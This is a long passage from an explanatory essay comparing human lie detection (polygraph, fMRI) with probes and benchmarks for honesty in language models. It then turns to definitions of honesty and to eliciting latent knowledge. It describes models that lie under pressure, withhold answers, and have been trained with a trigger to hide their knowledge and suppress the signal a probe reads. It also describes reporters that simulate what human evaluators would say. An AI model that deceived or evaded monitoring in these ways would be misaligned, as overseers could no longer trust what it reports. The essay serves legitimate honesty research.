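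In a 1959 experiment that Ben-Shakhar describes, David Lykken's test identified 88 per cent of the people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly flagged none of those who hadn't. In two studies of Israeli police cases, the tests wrongly flagged only 2 and 5 per cent of innocent suspects but missed 42 and 20 per cent of guilty ones. The police had asked an average of only about two questions per case, straight after a comparison-question test, which may have dulled the suspects' responses. Across the laboratory studies that the National Research Council reviewed, the median AUROC was 0.88 for concealed-information tests and 0.85 for comparison-question tests, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

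Recognition doesn't show that someone lied or committed the crime. An innocent suspect may have learned the details from a newspaper or the police. In one experiment, researchers reworded the questions to protect such people, but the test still wrongly identified half of them as guilty.

People can also learn to defeat both kinds of test by deliberately altering their physical responses. In a series of experiments that the National Research Council reviewed, very brief training made deceptive participants substantially harder to detect. These experiments used mock crimes, so the effect in real examinations could be larger or smaller.

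### Inferring lies from brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is more active. Researchers typically scan people while they lie and while they tell the truth, and look for regions that are more active during lies. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014), in *Functional MRI-based lie detection*, report that these often include the prefrontal, anterior cingulate and parietal cortex. Some early researchers claimed about 90 per cent accuracy for individuals, and according to *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, two companies formed in 2006 to sell the technique.

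Using activity in these regions to conclude that someone is lying is a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process. Suppose a region is active during 80 per cent of lies and 40 per cent of honest answers. If lies and honest answers are equally common, then when the region is active, there is a 67 per cent chance that the person is lying. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that the inference would be certain only if the activity never occurred without lying, and that brain states and mental states don't match one to one.

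Scans for recognition have a different limitation. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016), by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, describes an experiment in which people looked at faces. When they wrongly believed they had seen a face before, their brain activity was comparable to their activity when they correctly recognised one. This is a serious problem for a court that wants to know what happened, but less of one for someone studying belief, since the activity seems to follow what the person believes.

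In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a predictor trained on brain scans was detecting deception at all. The 33 participants played a game in which they could earn more by misleading another player about which option would pay that player more. In a control game, the payments were the same, but the messages only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so participants could be selfish without lying.

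The predictor distinguished each person's average scan for lies from their average scan for truthful messages with 78.8 per cent accuracy. But it also distinguished selfish from generous choices in the control game with 69.7 per cent accuracy, and the difference between the two figures wasn't statistically significant. Much of what it had learned was therefore not specific to lying.

Lee and colleagues tried to correct the predictor by replacing its weights *b* with

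*b* − (*c*·*b*/‖*c*‖²)*c*

where *c* is the pattern of brain activity that went with selfish choices. This is the same subtraction that researchers use to erase a truth direction, but applied to the predictor instead of the activity. The corrected predictor no longer tracked selfish choices in the control game. It could distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, but with an AUROC of only 0.533.

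### Do the same problems affect models?

No known signal in a model is unique to lying either. The deception probe that flagged a truthful company spokesperson also flagged harmless fiction. Researchers could test such probes with a design like Lee and colleagues' control game. They could let a sales agent reach the same target either by misleading customers about a product or by openly recommending a more expensive one, and check whether the probe flags only the misleading claims.

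In most laboratory experiments on lying, people lie because they are told to. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022) object in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* that following such an instruction, without any risk, is unlike real deception. Whether people expect to be caught can also matter. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, people who had committed a mock theft showed increased activity in certain brain regions when they lied, but only if they believed a lie detector was switched on.

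The AI Security Institute's study found a gap between prompted and trained lies, which suggests that results from instructed lies can be misleading for models too. But motivated lies are harder to study in models, because researchers can't assume that a model wants the reward they offer, and training it to deny something may not give it a reason to deceive.

A difference between averages may also be a poor guide to individual cases. When Lee and colleagues tried to detect lies from single choices instead of averaging each person's scans, the AUROC was 0.566. Suppose lying raises some measurement by half a standard deviation on average. Researchers with enough data would find the difference, but if they compared one lie with one honest answer, the lie would have the higher measurement only 64 per cent of the time.

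This is less of a problem for truth probes on simple facts, since they can classify individual statements almost perfectly. But Marks and Tegmark's truth direction is a difference between averages, and almost any two sets of statements will have different average activations. Finding such a difference between a model's lies and its honest answers therefore doesn't show that a probe can judge a particular reply.

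It is hard to establish independently who lied, both in polygraph research and in research on language models. Polygraph studies that use confessions to confirm lies can miss the best-concealed ones, and so can studies that rely on a model organism's chain of thought to reveal its hidden belief. But researchers who train a model to hold a belief at least know which belief they were trying to produce, while a police examiner has no such knowledge about a suspect.

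### When lies are rare

The National Research Council illustrated a further problem by imagining an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council assumed an AUROC of 0.90, higher than it thought the evidence justified. The table shows the results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
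| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The lower threshold would put nearly 1,600 loyal employees under suspicion, and the higher one would miss most of the spies. The Council concluded that agencies shouldn't rely on the polygraph to screen employees, and that if they used it at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that rarely lies. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its replies is a lie. A detector catches 73.2 per cent of lies, as the deception probe that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt did in one test, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are lies, and the detector catches about 73 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. Only about 7 per cent of its alarms are therefore lies:

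73.2/(73.2 + 999) = 0.068

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent, without the detector missing more lies, for half of the flagged replies to be lies. Researchers could instead run a second detector on the flagged replies. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 84 per cent of the replies flagged by both would be lies. But both would flag only 54 per cent of all lies.

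Doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the Council noted that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. Researchers can check a model's flagged reply in other ways, such as changing the conversation or intervening on the activations. False alarms also usually do less harm with models, because checking a reply takes time and computing power but doesn't put anyone's career at risk.

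### A concealed-information test for models

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) adapts the concealed-information test to find answers that a model encodes but doesn't give. The method presents a multiple-choice question and compares the model's activations for the last token of each option. For questions the model can answer, Dingeto subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the correct one, then averages these differences to get a recognition direction. On a new question, the method selects the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction.

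Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. A probe identified the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 70 to 87 per cent, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions the models couldn't answer. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Dingeto used more than two options and fitted the probe's direction to honest answers because, with only two options, a probe could succeed by detecting which answer the model was about to give and choosing the other.

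The method also scored 93 per cent on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to answer properly only when given a password. When Dingeto instead used unlearning, a form of training meant to remove knowledge, the method's score on questions about the removed material fell from 85 to 39 per cent, close to the 35 per cent for questions the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore distinguish some models that withhold an answer from some that have lost it.

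Like the test for people, the test for language models detects recognition rather than lying. The results also don't show whether the direction represents truth or what reliable sources assert.

### What is different about examining a model

Researchers with access to all of a model's activations can repeat a test exactly. In people, responses weaken with repetition, and measurements from brain scans are often inconsistent. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* cites an average reliability of 0.397 between repeated fMRI measurements, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Exact repetition removes this source of error, but a probe run again on the same activations will repeat any mistakes it made the first time.

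Researchers can also intervene on a model to test whether it uses what they measure. When Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations for a wrong option, Gemma 2 chose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's choices, though adding it usually didn't change the answer. The polygraph and fMRI studies described here only measured responses and had no comparable way to test whether those responses played a causal role.

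However, training can change a model much more thoroughly than a person can alter their breathing or heart rate. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma 2 to hide its answers and suppress the recognition signal unless the prompt contained a trigger. The model still answered 71 per cent of questions correctly with the trigger. When the trigger was absent, the method's score fell to 34 per cent, close to the 31 per cent for unknown questions, and more powerful probes did no better. Yet the model must still have been using information about the correct option to avoid it, because it chose that option only 11 per cent of the time without the trigger, well below chance.

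This model and the one that had undergone unlearning scored almost the same. An auditor who got such a score couldn't conclude that a model had lost its knowledge unless she had other reasons to rule out training that hid it. Developers might cause this problem by accident if they used probe readings to train a model. Dingeto's training made the model's activations for the different options almost identical, which is a possible clue. But an auditor would need the original model for comparison, and further training might remove the clue.

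## Defining honesty as agreement between representation and assertion

A lie detector checks whether a model's assertions conflict with what it represents as true. The same comparison provides a definition of honesty, on which a model's assertion that *p* is honest if the model represents *p* as true.

Under this definition, a model's assertion is honest if it meets three conditions. First, the model must have an internal state with the content *p* that plays the role of a belief, so supposing that Paris is in Italy for a novel doesn't count. Second, the model's output must assert *p*, so a line of dialogue in the novel doesn't count either. Third, the two contents must match. If the model asserts *p* while representing *p* as false, it is lying.

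Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that researchers have no agreed definition of honesty for AI. An influential 2021 paper mostly equated honesty with accuracy, though defining it as accuracy alone would make every sincere mistake dishonest. Later work added admitting ignorance or not flattering users to the definition.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) separates honesty from truthfulness with the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. Suppose he always believes them but sometimes favours the home team, which would benefit from an offside call. He calls offside in all four cases in the table.

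| | The player was offside | The player was onside |
|---|---|---|
| Honest call | The linesmen correctly report offside, and he repeats it. | The linesmen wrongly report offside, and he repeats it. |
| Dishonest call | The linesmen wrongly report onside, and he ignores them to help the home team. | The linesmen correctly report onside, and he ignores them to help the home team. |

A test that checked only whether his calls were true would reward the dishonest call in the left-hand column and penalise the honest mistake.

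### An agent's best guess

Friedl and colleagues compare two causal models, which show how variables influence one another and with what probabilities. One describes the world as it is, and the other describes it as the agent believes it to be. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable *Y*, such as yesterday's weather, and it answers *y* after observing *o*. If P_A is probability according to the agent's own model, then:

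the answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*

the answer is honest if P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. The agent is honest only if all its answers are honest, including those it would give if conditions changed.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter that sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not of sunshine. Suppose half of all days are sunny and the rest cloudy, and the rain gauge stays dry on 84 per cent of sunny days and 36 per cent of cloudy ones. If the agent knows this and sees only that the gauge is dry, it gives sunshine a probability of

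(0.5 × 0.84)/(0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36) = 0.42/0.60 = 0.7

If the agent believes a dry day was sunny, it is honest when it says "It was sunny", even if the day was cloudy. Saying "It was cloudy" would then be dishonest, although true. Better reasoning wouldn't prevent such mistakes, because 30 per cent of dry days are cloudy and the gauge doesn't show which. By always answering "sunny" on dry days, the agent would be right 70 per cent of the time. If it answered "sunny" on a random 70 per cent of dry days and "cloudy" on the rest, it would be right only 58 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of its answers would be dishonest because they would contradict its belief.

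The formula leaves out how confident the agent is. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, and rain and fog 0.3 each, "It was sunny" counts as honest even though the agent thinks it is probably false. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent is being asked for its best guess. They note that it could instead be asked what it believes outright or how confident it is, and that honesty would then need a different definition. People usually take a flat assertion to express a belief, so an honest agent should at least say when it is only guessing.

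The formula also doesn't specify where the agent's probabilities are. Friedl and colleagues allow the agent to represent the world explicitly or implicitly. Their definition requires an assertion to agree with an internal state only if some state in the agent represents these probabilities.

### When honest answers are also true

Developers usually can't observe a model's best guess, but they can check whether some of its answers are true. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's answer about a variable is honest exactly when it is true, if two main conditions hold. The agent's observations must determine the answer, and the agent must perform close to optimally under every change to its environment. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a capable weather reporter stops trusting it and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

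The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent this capable must have a nearly accurate causal model. The model's error is at most roughly proportional to δ, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the observations determine the answer, the correct answer has a probability of 1 in the true model and at least 1 − *k*δ in the agent's model, where *k* is a constant. When *k*δ is below 0.5, no other answer can be as probable, so the agent's best guess is correct.

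Either condition can fail without the other. If the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, a referee who trusts them will make some honest mistakes, however well he reasons. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he ignores their reports because he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them. He has all the information he needs, but his model of its source is inaccurate.

The theorem also assumes that the agent and the true model use the same variables and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. The agent's answer may affect its reward directly, but not the other variables that determine the reward, so the theorem doesn't cover predicting a bank run when the prediction could start one. The best way to answer must differ between some of the conditions the agent could face. Even under these assumptions, the result holds only for "almost all" environments.

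The theorem's conditions are too demanding for it to show that a current language model is honest whenever its answers are true. A model may have enough information to determine where Paris is, but not whether a particular patient will recover. Good performance on a benchmark is also far weaker evidence than near-optimal performance under every possible change.

Rewarding true answers can still encourage honesty when the theorem doesn't apply. If the weather reporter earns one point for each correct answer, it expects 0.7 points for "sunny" and 0.3 for "cloudy", so it does best by giving the answer it thinks is more likely. But if the checkers make predictable mistakes, the agent earns more by giving the answer they will accept. Friedl and colleagues also prove that even perfect checking during training doesn't guarantee honest answers to later questions that the checkers would get wrong.

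### Measuring belief by consistent answers

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released MASK, a test of honesty that requires no access to a model's activations. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie only if the speaker intends someone to accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie.

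Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a factual claim, such as whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at the San Diego Zoo. One prompt pressures the model to answer falsely, for instance by putting it in charge of a company's press statements. In separate conversations, the researchers ask a neutral question about the claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief.

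Another language model then identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral one. If they differ, the reply under pressure counts as a lie. Evasive replies form a separate category. The researchers also measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. In some examples the prompt supplies the facts, and the researchers assume that the tested model believes them. They wrote the prompts so that false answers could mislead someone, but they didn't check whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

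Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten prominent ones, the share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2, and all ten gave the honest answer in less than half of the cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Smaller models scored higher on honesty partly because they more often had no consistent belief to contradict, but a weaker negative correlation between computing power and honesty remained when the researchers excluded those cases.

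A manual check of 150 results agreed with the automatic procedure on 86 per cent. When GPT-4o was asked, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answer had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's labels 84 per cent of the time. These checks suggest most labels are reasonable, though a model can be wrong about whether it lied.

MASK's main score is the share of replies that aren't lies, so a model can also score well by evading questions or having no beliefs. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 87 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it answered honestly in 14 per cent of cases, compared with Claude's 48 per cent. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested counting only honest answers and lies, which makes the small model honest 51 per cent of the time and Claude 64 per cent.

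Scores have risen a lot since the original study. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is now 96.3 per cent, though it was already 96.1 per cent on Scale AI's *MASK*, an earlier version from September 2025. According to Scale Labs, about 25 to 35 per cent of each model's replies are evasive or show no clear belief. A model that scored 96 per cent with 30 per cent of its replies in this group would have given the honest answer only 66 per cent of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of results, gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

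Developers also change the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9 per cent, up from 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5, on a version of the test that doesn't count obvious role play as lying. Excluding role play fits the requirement that a lie must be an assertion, but it makes these figures hard to compare with the 71.9 per cent that the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives for Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025.

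MASK and a measure based on internal states would give different results for a model that always lied about something. The model organisms that deny knowing the user's gender also deny it under neutral questioning, so MASK would classify the denial as their belief and count it as honest. The opposite error can occur when pressure changes what a model believes, because MASK would record a lie even if the model was honest both times. Ren and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence. A model could also represent a claim as true throughout but answer inconsistently when the wording changes. MASK would then assign the model no belief, while a good probe might detect one.

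### No belief, or several

A model may assert that the Seine contains an even number of fish without representing the claim as true or false. This assertion is neither honest nor a lie, because no internal state matches it or conflicts with it. The definition can account for this kind of bluffing if it allows a third category instead of treating every assertion that isn't a lie as honest.

Friedl and colleagues' formula gives the wrong answer here. If the agent gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.5 each, both are best guesses, so it can honestly assert either. Accepting "I don't know" as an answer and requiring a higher probability for an assertion would solve this. But the formula doesn't apply if the agent has no variable for what the question is about. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases and leave open what honesty would mean in them.

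Conflicting representations cause a different problem, though the evidence that models have conflicting beliefs is still limited. If an assertion were honest whenever it matched any of the model's representations, a model that represented both *p* and not-*p* could never lie about *p*. If it had to match all of them, the definition would wrongly count Lewis as dishonest when he sincerely said that Nassau Street ran east–west, because some of his other beliefs implied that it didn't.

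A better rule compares the assertion with whichever state guides the model's other behaviour in the same conversation. Under this rule, a model that concedes that 2 + 2 = 5 but asks for four chairs for two couples isn't being honest. A drawback is that the rule would count the Bird Labs model's denials to free-plan customers as honest if the goal did not affect those conversations.

### Agreement by coincidence

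Suppose faulty training makes a model answer "yes" to every question. When someone asks whether Paris is in France, it says "yes". This answer matches the model's representation of Paris as being in France, so the three-part definition classifies it as honest. That classification is wrong because the model would also have said "yes" if asked whether Paris is in Japan.

The definition can be repaired by requiring the model to assert *p* because it represents *p* as true. Researchers could test this by steering the representation. The assertion must still match the representation, because a liar's answers also depend on its beliefs.

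Friedl and colleagues deal with the coincidence in another way, by defining an honest agent in terms of all its answers. The model that always says "yes" fails because of its answer about Japan, although its answer about France still counts as honest. In practice, researchers can test only some answers, so a model that says whatever its evaluators would accept can pass if the evaluators are right about every question in the test.

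### True but misleading

Suppose a travel assistant knows that a train has broken down on the way. A passenger's sister asks whether the train is on time, and the assistant replies, "It left on time." The reply misleads her, but it is honest on the agreement definition because the assistant believes what it said. MASK doesn't measure this kind of deception because Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out deception by withholding information.

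The definition could also cover what the model intends the listener to conclude. The assistant's reply would then be dishonest because the assistant believes the implied claim, that the train is still on time, is false. Researchers would have to identify both the intended conclusion and the model's belief about it, which a truth probe applied to the reply can't do. The broader definition still wouldn't cover an assistant that doesn't mention the breakdown because nobody asks.

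It therefore seems better to keep the narrow definition and treat not misleading people as a separate requirement.

### Changing the belief instead of the assertion

The definition is most likely to cause trouble when developers use it as a training target. Suppose a model represents the probability that a drug is safe as *r* = 0.1 but asserts that the drug is safe with a confidence of *a* = 1. If developers penalise the disagreement with a loss of (*a* − *r*)², the loss is 0.81. Lowering *a* reduces the loss at an initial rate of 2(*a* − *r*) = 1.8, and raising *r* reduces it at the same rate. The loss alone therefore doesn't favour correcting the assertion over making the model believe it.

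Slocum and colleagues showed that training on false documents can implant beliefs, so this is more than a mathematical possibility. If the model came to believe that the drug was safe, its assertion would be honest under this definition. This is the right result, since a person who has convinced herself of a falsehood isn't lying when she repeats it. But the training would have destroyed the information that the developers wanted the model to report.

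Developers could instead take *r* from a copy of the model saved before training, so that only a change in the assertion would reduce the loss. Training would then not reward the model for changing its belief, though it might still alter the belief in other ways. The loss would also penalise the model for honestly reporting anything it had learned since the copy was saved.

Training might also change only the activations a probe reads, much as Dingeto's training hid the recognition signal. The model would still be lying under this definition, but the probe would miss the lie because its reading would agree with what the model said.

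A model's honesty score can rise because its assertions become more honest, its beliefs change or its replies become more evasive. Ren and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to make its activations more like those it has when a prompt tells it to be honest. Its honesty score rose by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 8.8 when they only instructed it to be honest. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports that honesty training reduced lying. Either improvement could have had any of these causes. Comparing the models' neutral answers and rates of evasion before and after training would help to tell them apart.

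## What eliciting latent knowledge assumes about belief

Developers most need honest answers to questions they can't check, but they can't directly reward honesty on those questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem, known as ELK, of how to train a system to report what it knows, including about things its trainers can't see.

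### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions whose videos look good to them.

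Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might keep thieves out, while another lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People would rate the two plans equally because the videos look the same. But the predictor presumably has to keep track of the picture to predict the second video, since otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues say that, intuitively, the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone.

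To extract this knowledge, developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator expresses what the predictor has worked out in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

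| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves an obvious fake | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | No |

If people label every training case correctly, both reporters match all the labels and have the same loss. If people make predictable mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them. For example, if 50 of 10,000 labels are predictably wrong, the translator's answers differ from those 50 labels, while the simulator's answers match all 10,000.

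An obvious remedy is to include cases that would fool an observer. One person could operate the building, try to deceive another, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitated the observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that checked for every trick a person could think of might do as well as the translator. That reporter would still miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

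### Four assumptions

For a direct translator to exist, there must be a fact about what the predictor knows, and the predictor must hold that knowledge in internal states the reporter can read. There must also be a way to map those states onto the questions people ask. For training to find the translator, the map must be simple enough to learn.

Christiano and colleagues assume that there is often a fact about what a system knows, but they don't claim to define knowledge formally. They limit the problem to "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. They also list signs that together strongly suggest knowledge. For example, the system can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation is robustly correlated with whether the diamond is there, in a way that helps explain the system's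 low loss. They don't consider these signs necessary, and they allow that a system might show them all without really knowing.

The signs that concern the system's computation closely resemble the conditions for representation discussed earlier. The correlation provides information, and its contribution to the low loss is both evidence of use and the kind of history that teleosemantics requires. ELK, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, therefore relies on something close to representationalism.

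However, these signs don't distinguish belief from supposition. The predictor evaluates many plans that the system will never carry out. When the predictor represents the diamond as gone, it represents what would happen under a particular plan, much as a novelist represents Paris as Italian for a story. At most, the predictor believes that the diamond would be gone if the system carried out the plan. That conditional belief is enough for choosing a plan, but it is different from believing that the diamond is gone.

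A dispositionalist could agree that the predictor has this conditional belief, because it would predict an empty pedestal if the picture in front of the camera fell down. But she would deny that the belief must be an internal state. On her view, two predictors that made the same predictions in all circumstances would know the same things, even if a reporter could translate the activations of only one. An interpretationist might also say there is no fact to elicit when several interpretations fit the predictions equally well. Both could still use a reporter's answers as evidence of how the predictor would behave.

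Christiano and colleagues are more cautious about the map from internal states to human questions. They say they can't specify exactly what it should do, "or even why we should expect" it to exist. They are hopeful because people and the predictor both make good predictions about the same world. If both sets of concepts correspond to reality, it should be possible to translate one into the other. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes learning this map as the core difficulty.

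Christiano and colleagues don't assume that the map is simple, and much of their report examines what happens if it isn't. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. If that model takes a million parameters and translation takes 100,000, the penalty favours the translator. But a larger predictor with less familiar concepts might require 10 million parameters for translation, in which case the same penalty would favour the simulator.

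Penalising computation is more promising, because a reporter that translates the predictor's latent knowledge can reuse the predictor's work. But a reporter could also save computation by stopping once it established that no person would notice a theft. Christiano and colleagues found no method that worked regardless of how training shaped the predictor. Christiano put the chance that such a method was possible at perhaps 50 per cent.

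Truth probes provide some evidence that the map from a model's internal representations to human concepts can be simple, since a single direction often separates true statements about where cities are from false ones. But language models learn about cities from human descriptions, so their concepts are more likely to match ours than those of a system trained to predict video.

A simple map can also read the wrong state. A linear probe is far too small to contain a model of human reasoning, but it could read a language model's own representation of what people would conclude, and so behave like a human simulator.

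### When nothing corresponds to "diamond"

An honest answer may still be possible even if the predictor represents the world as atoms and has no state that stands for diamonds. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the predictor represents what is at each position in space, and a reporter finds the diamond by checking those positions. No single state means that the diamond is in the room, but the states together determine whether it is, just as the positions of cities on a map determine the distances between them.

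Christiano and colleagues also imagine someone asking an AI whether a chair is the one she sat in a minute ago. The AI represents only physical fields that constantly change, but it should still say yes if nothing has happened to the chair. In human terms, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If someone has swapped it for a lookalike, this explanation is false, and the AI shouldn't endorse it. They consider an answer good if it correctly distinguishes the ordinary explanation of what people see from an abnormal one.

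This standard works less well when the human concept is defective. People once blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Suppose ten people catch flu at a party, and someone who believes in miasma asks an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues suggest the AI should say yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had made the guests ill, they say, the AI should say no. They concede that the boundaries are less clear here and wouldn't treat such a case as convincing evidence that a method fails.

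But "yes" is a doubtful example of honesty. An AI that knows about viruses represents the guests as infected, not as having breathed bad air. Answering "yes" might help the person predict who will fall ill, but it would also confirm a theory that the AI represents as false. It would be more honest to say that an infection spread at the party and that miasma doesn't exist, although narrow elicitation doesn't require this explanation.

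Whether an answer about the diamond reports a belief depends partly on how much computation it takes to translate the predictor's states into that answer. If the answer follows easily from what the predictor represents, it is an implicit belief, like most people's belief that wild zebras don't wear coats. If the reporter has to do a long calculation, the answer may be true and useful, but it looks more like something the reporter worked out than something the predictor believed. If the predictor's states don't determine an answer at all, the honest answer is "I don't know."

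Protecting the diamond in ELK requires less than a report of what the model believes. If something happened that people couldn't understand, Christiano and colleagues would accept "something beyond your ken happened" as an explanation. They want to rule out the answer that everything is normal when it isn't.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues avoid the mismatch by assuming that people and the AI system use the same variables. They then prove a general version of the problem with the two reporters.

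In one example, developers train an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Later, the agent will judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code without a mistake, both policies score 1,000 out of 1,000. When the code contains a fault that the engineer would miss, an honest agent that detects the fault labels the code "incorrect", while an agent that predicts the engineer's answer labels it "correct".

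The theorem has three main conditions. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. The evaluator's judgements determine the agent's reward. For all the developers know, training could produce any agent that performs optimally in all the training conditions. Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of being honest.

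The proof compares an agent that aims to give the answer most likely to be true with one that aims to match the evaluator. In training, the same answers are best for both aims, so both agents perform optimally. Training that favors neither agent may therefore produce either one, and their answers differ when the evaluator is wrong.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the engineer randomly misses 30 per cent of faults, the agent still does best by reporting the faults it finds. If she always misses a certain kind of fault, every optimal agent will dishonestly report that code with such faults is correct.

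The theorem about perfect evaluators shows that correct feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty unless something else favours the honest agent. This is a weaker result than the paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests. It follows quite directly from the assumption of indifference, and it shows that training may produce a dishonest agent without showing how likely that is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, although developers don't know whether they favour honesty.

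Methods that use internal states could provide that preference, so the theorem doesn't exclude them. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to give feedback during training. But access to activations isn't enough, because the reporter in the diamond example reads the predictor's internal states and can still learn to simulate a person. The method also has to favour a reporter that uses the right states, and training against a probe can make those states harder for the probe to detect.

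### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on whether probes could recover correct answers from models that gave wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions to make 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In arithmetic, for instance, the model learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob, so it would call 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37 + 15 = 52 false.

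The most important test resembled the ELK problem. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in prompts with Alice, then applied them to the hardest quarter in prompts with Bob. The probes therefore had to work on harder questions and in a setting where the model gave wrong answers. They report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

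The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79 and recovered 75 per cent of the gap between the floor (0.53) and the ceiling (0.87). Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89 per cent.

Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Contrast-consistent search can learn from questions that people can't label, but this was no advantage here. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained without labels on all the questions.

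Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model's answers were untrustworthy without having to find the right answers. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions that produced unusual responses. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well on three sets where the model answered similarly for both characters, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting Bob's name.

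The experiment shows that activations can contain the correct answer while the model gives a wrong one. But Alice's answers are correct, so a probe could succeed by detecting what Alice would say. Probes trained on Bob's answers also generalised in a way that didn't follow the model's output, which suggests that the activations contain both characters' answers whichever character is named. To separate the model's knowledge from its simulation of Alice, researchers would need questions that Alice gets wrong and the model could answer correctly. The experiment had no such questions, which would be its equivalent of the undetectable theft.

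### Activation oracles

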